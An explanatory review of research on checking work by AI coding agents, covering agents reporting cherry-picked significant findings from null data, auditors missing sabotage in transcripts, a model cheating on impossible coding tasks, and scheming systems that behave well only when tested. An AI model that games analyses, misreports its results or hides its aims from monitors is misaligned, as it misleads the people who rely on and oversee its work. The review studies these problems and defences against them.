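Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked agents for one compelling, defensible finding from each. The agents could choose which participants to include and which of nine outcomes, measured at two dates, to report. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of the trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%.

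The analyses themselves were mostly sound. When the researchers ran Luna's programs on new data that again contained no effect, the programs gave significant results only 4–6% of the time, as they should. The high rates arose because the agents chose an analysis after seeing the data. The agents were asked for a compelling finding, which encouraged this, although they were also told to discuss how exploratory the finding was. Three of the four agents did correct for multiple tests somewhere in nearly all their significant reports, but they never gave the corrected p-value as their main finding.

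Reviewers who see only the chosen analysis will usually approve it. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs about questions such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. The agents often reached opposite conclusions from the same data. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160 analyses. Human experts were given 40 analyses, and for 31 of them, most of the assigned experts also found no major error. The reviewers saw about as much detail as a published paper would contain, so they could not detect selective reporting.

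Newer agents seem harder to steer by assigning them beliefs. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced the effect with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model used in the original experiment, but it disappeared with Sonnet 5.5 and Luna. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) also found that telling agents to select the result closest to a hypothesis barely changed their estimates. Yet Luna, which was unaffected by its assigned beliefs, was the model that reported significant results in 98% of the trials where no true effect existed. An agent unaffected by one kind of pressure may still be affected by another, so a verifier can't rely on the agent's record from a different task.

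### Reading the record

Checkers detect faults in an agent's research much better when they can see its logs and code. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested an AI checker on projects by two systems that carry out machine-learning research from start to finish. Half the projects had a fault such as selective reporting. The checker was right 51% of the time with only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time with the logs and code as well. For selective reporting, its detection rate rose from 32% to 67%, while its false alarm rate barely changed (25% and 27%).

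People can introduce the same fault through their requests. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) concerns agents that help companies compare versions of a product. One user asked an agent to look for valid reasons to remove a particular date from the data. The company now audits completed sessions for such requests, and for searches through many measures or time periods for a significant result. These searches used to take an analyst hours, which limited how often people did them.

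Full records don't guarantee that auditors will detect sabotage. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors with full records scored 0.59, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Their score was not significantly better than chance.

A complete record also leaves out the analyses an agent would have run on different data. Suppose the agent in the drug trial looks at a chart, notices that older rural women did well, and tests only that subgroup. The log contains one test. But if young men in cities had done well by chance, the agent would have tested them instead, so the p-value still overstates the evidence.

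### New data, fixed plans and reruns

The most direct remedy is to replicate the study with new data. If the drug does nothing, the lucky subgroup has only a 5% chance of looking significant again, and half of those results would point the other way. Replication works even if the verifier doesn't know how the agent found the result, but it requires a second trial.

Preregistration means committing to an analysis before the data exist. This prevents an agent from choosing an analysis to fit the results, but the agent can then follow up unexpected findings only if it labels the results as exploratory.

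Gunsilius and colleagues propose a third method for cases where the agent has already seen all the data. They keep the agent's analysis program fixed and run it on many random samples of the data. They then restart the agent on some samples where the program gives a p-value at least as low as the original, and on some where it doesn't. Let *a* be the share of reruns in the first group that choose the original analysis again, and *b* the share in the second. The corrected p-value is

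*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, *a* equals *b* and the p-value stays the same. The more the agent favours the analysis when it looks good, the larger the correction.

The researchers tried this on the data from a 1994 paper that used a survey of fast-food restaurants to study a rise in New Jersey's minimum wage. Luna found that the rise increased employment, with a p-value of 0.025. It chose the same analysis in 12.6% of the reruns where the result looked at least that good and in 7.2% of the others. Correcting for this gives a p-value of 0.043, which is still below 0.05, but the uncertainty range from the limited number of reruns extends to 0.052.

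The table compares the available checks on the simulated employment programme. The last two columns show how often each check detected an effect that the researchers had added, which raised employment by 6.2 or 9.6 percentage points.

| Basis for accepting a finding | False findings, no effect | 6.2-point effect detected | 9.6-point effect detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna's own p-value | 98% | 100% | 100% |
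| One test fixed in advance | 5% | 79% | 99% |
| Luna's analysis on new data | 4–6% | 68% | 98% |
| Correction using 240 reruns | 2% | 49% | 88% |

The correction removes nearly all the false findings but misses half of the smaller real effects. A simpler option is to let the agent explore the data from half the participants and reserve the other half for one final test, though someone has to set that half aside before the agent starts. If the agent picked the right outcome, the final test would also detect the smaller effect about half the time, without any reruns.

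Reruns become expensive when an agent has many analyses to choose from. If it always reports the best of 200 independent subgroups, the correction should raise a p-value of 0.003 to about 0.45. But the agent would choose the same subgroup in only about 1 in 360 of the less favourable samples, so measuring *b* would take thousands of reruns. In 19 of 99 cases from the simulated trials, none of the 640 reruns reproduced the original analysis. Each analysis in Miao and colleagues' experiment cost about $1.68, so 640 reruns at that price would cost nearly $1,100.

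The method also assumes that the agent describes its analyses truthfully and that nobody revised the agent's instructions after seeing results. It therefore offers little protection against an agent that tries to deceive the verifier.

Miao and colleagues instead use reruns to find out whether other reasonable analyses would support the same conclusion. For the immigration question, their agents produced 4,392 analyses that passed AI review, for about $100 in total. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate, but the results ranged from strongly negative to significantly positive. A verifier can see where a reported result falls in that range. An extreme result is a warning sign, although an honest study of a subgroup with a real effect could also produce one.

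A result can look ordinary among the alternatives and still have been selected for its significance. Using the same immigration data, Gunsilius and colleagues examined a finding that was unremarkable among 811 alternatives. Luna was still 2.4 times as likely to choose that finding when it looked at least as significant as it had originally.

Preregistration needs an extra step when an AI model produces the data. A researcher might use a model to judge from food diaries whether people ate less after a treatment. The model is already available, so the researcher can try different instructions until it gives the desired answer, and only then register the plan. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) suggest registering the full procedure and running it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

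The researchers tested this on food diaries with no treatment and on peer reviews from 2020, which they assumed people had written. A procedure counted as manipulated if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or judged the second day's food lower in calories at least 53% of the time. About 73% of the manipulated procedures failed on the next model. After the researchers registered their own experiment, six of seven failed on the first new model.

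The 53% threshold for the diaries was low, since a model guessing at random on the 100 pairs of days would reach it about 31% of the time. Some of these procedures may therefore have succeeded by luck and then failed for the same reason. Catching lucky results is still useful, because selective reporting often relies on them. The main drawbacks are that researchers have to wait for a new model and that about a quarter of the manipulated results still get through.

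### Safety research without a safe test

Replicating a drug trial can expose a false result before many people rely on it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, has no equally safe test of its final conclusion. They consider a plan in which AI agents study whether the next, more capable system is "scheming", or pursuing a hidden goal, and the research produces an overall estimate of the risk. If that estimate is too low, developers may discover the mistake only after deploying a dangerous system.

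The paper assumes that the agents doing the research aren't scheming. Their work is still hard to check because it includes tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, someone has to decide how much a model's honesty in a test reveals about its behaviour when the stakes are real. The paper gives several reasons why mistakes in such work may be harder to find when AI agents make them.

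**Training for approval.** If people reward research that looks right to them, training removes only the mistakes they notice. Wen and colleagues' experiment supports this, since reviewers accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, although critics dispute how typical that training was. Bowkis and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. This shows that a model may try to appear successful, but they acknowledge that many such errors are fairly easy to catch.

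The argument also doesn't show that the number of hidden mistakes will rise. Suppose a body of research contains 80 mistakes that reviewers would catch and 20 that they would miss. If training removes 72 of the first kind and none of the second, the hidden share rises from 20% to 71%, but the number of hidden mistakes stays at 20. The danger is that reviewers now find only eight mistakes and conclude that the research has become much more reliable. A comparison showing that reviewers missed fewer mistakes per paper after training than before would be evidence against the premise.

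Experts may miss mistakes by AI agents more often than equally serious mistakes by people, because the agents' mistakes can be unfamiliar. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. This example is plausible, but it is not a measurement. A blind comparison could test whether experts catch both groups' mistakes equally often. In data analysis, agents seem more similar to human researchers than the premise suggests. Miao and colleagues found that their agents had tried the methods used in about 80% of the analyses that human researchers reported.

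**Arguments people can't follow.** An alignment method for a much more capable system might depend on concepts that no human understands. AI has produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody can explain from beginning to end, but a small program could check it. No such program can check a judgement about whether an experiment is relevant. The idea that alignment might depend on concepts beyond human understanding is a prediction, since there is no example yet of a successful alignment method that people can't evaluate. It would be less plausible if agents could reliably turn their arguments into simpler ones that experts could check, or into predictions that experiments could test.

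Agents with the same weights and training are likely to make the same mistakes, as AI graders often do. In one small example, Gunsilius and colleagues restarted Luna 20 times on the full immigration data, and it led with the same analysis 13 times. Agreement among 20 such agents would therefore be much weaker evidence than 20 independent opinions. Shared mistakes would be less of a concern if agents from different developers made largely unrelated errors, but agreement between those agents is hard to interpret. In Miao and colleagues' study, agents from two developers ranked human results by extremeness in nearly the same order, perhaps because of the data or perhaps because the agents share habits.

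These premises make hidden errors plausible, but nobody has shown that alignment research by AI agents contains more of them than comparable human research.

### Sound studies and an overconfident conclusion

The overall estimate can be wrong even if every study is right. Suppose developers initially think there is a 50% chance that a new system is scheming. Ten studies then each produce a result that is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is scheming. If the studies are independent, the odds in favour of safety become 2¹⁰ to 1, so the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

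Now suppose all ten studies rely on the same theory of how AI models form their behaviour, and there is a 10% chance that it is false. If it is, the studies provide no evidence and the chance of scheming remains 50%. The overall chance is then 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or about 5%, which is fifty times the first estimate. The mistake comes from counting the studies as independent, and it could happen even if each paper honestly stated that its result depends on the theory. A hundred more studies that rely on the same theory would not bring the risk below 5%.

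Many studies can fail together if they share an assumption, so a conclusion they support may be less robust to errors than it seems. Bowkis and colleagues note that some of these links between studies will be hard to see, and that they can change. If a new system learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't may become unreliable at once. Asking an agent to select a few key studies makes the evidence easier to combine, but the conclusion then depends on the agent's choice.

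Safety engineers already draw networks showing how pieces of evidence depend on one another, which can make known links visible. Prover-estimator debate also requires probabilities for combinations of sub-claims. But someone still has to notice a shared assumption, or judge how likely it is to be true.

### Checking the researcher as well as the research

Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, partly because a verifier can examine both the finished work (output-focused evaluation) and what produced it, including the AI system and how developers trained it (process-focused evaluation). Someone assessing the accuracy of a physics textbook could check the equations or find out how its authors wrote and reviewed it. People use both methods with colleagues, whose work is easier to trust if they are clearly trying to get the right answer.

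Logs and reruns provide process evidence about one study. Carlsmith also counts as process evidence broader tests of how an AI system behaves where people can check its work, and attempts to understand its internal workings. Both could help predict how the system will behave where people can't check its work. A scheming system might behave well only in the tests, so this evidence is much weaker until developers can rule out scheming.

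Carlsmith also separates empirical research from conceptual research. Empirical researchers can run another experiment or test a further prediction, and scientists have settled disputes fairly well this way. In conceptual work, such as deciding whether an overall safety strategy makes sense, people can often only think and argue, and they can disagree for decades. He suggests automating empirical research first, then using it to develop better ways of checking conceptual work. The first goal would be research as good as that of the best human experts, which should be easier to evaluate than research far beyond them. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve similar problems in fields such as biology.

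The simulated trials partly support this view. Agents produced false findings at very high rates in purely empirical work, but new data would have exposed about 95% of them. This check only works if someone collects the data, and empirical work still includes judgements about what to measure and how much a result matters. Bowkis and colleagues think much of alignment research involves such judgements.

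Carlsmith accepts that combining the evidence into a safety case is partly conceptual work, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much of that work is needed and whether people can do it reliably without depending on AI. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing ways to review a model's work, using research problems that people solved after the model's training data ended. Non-experts would try to solve these problems with the model's help, using different review methods, and researchers would compare the non-experts' conclusions with the known results. This could show which review methods are effective, but only for problems that people have solved.
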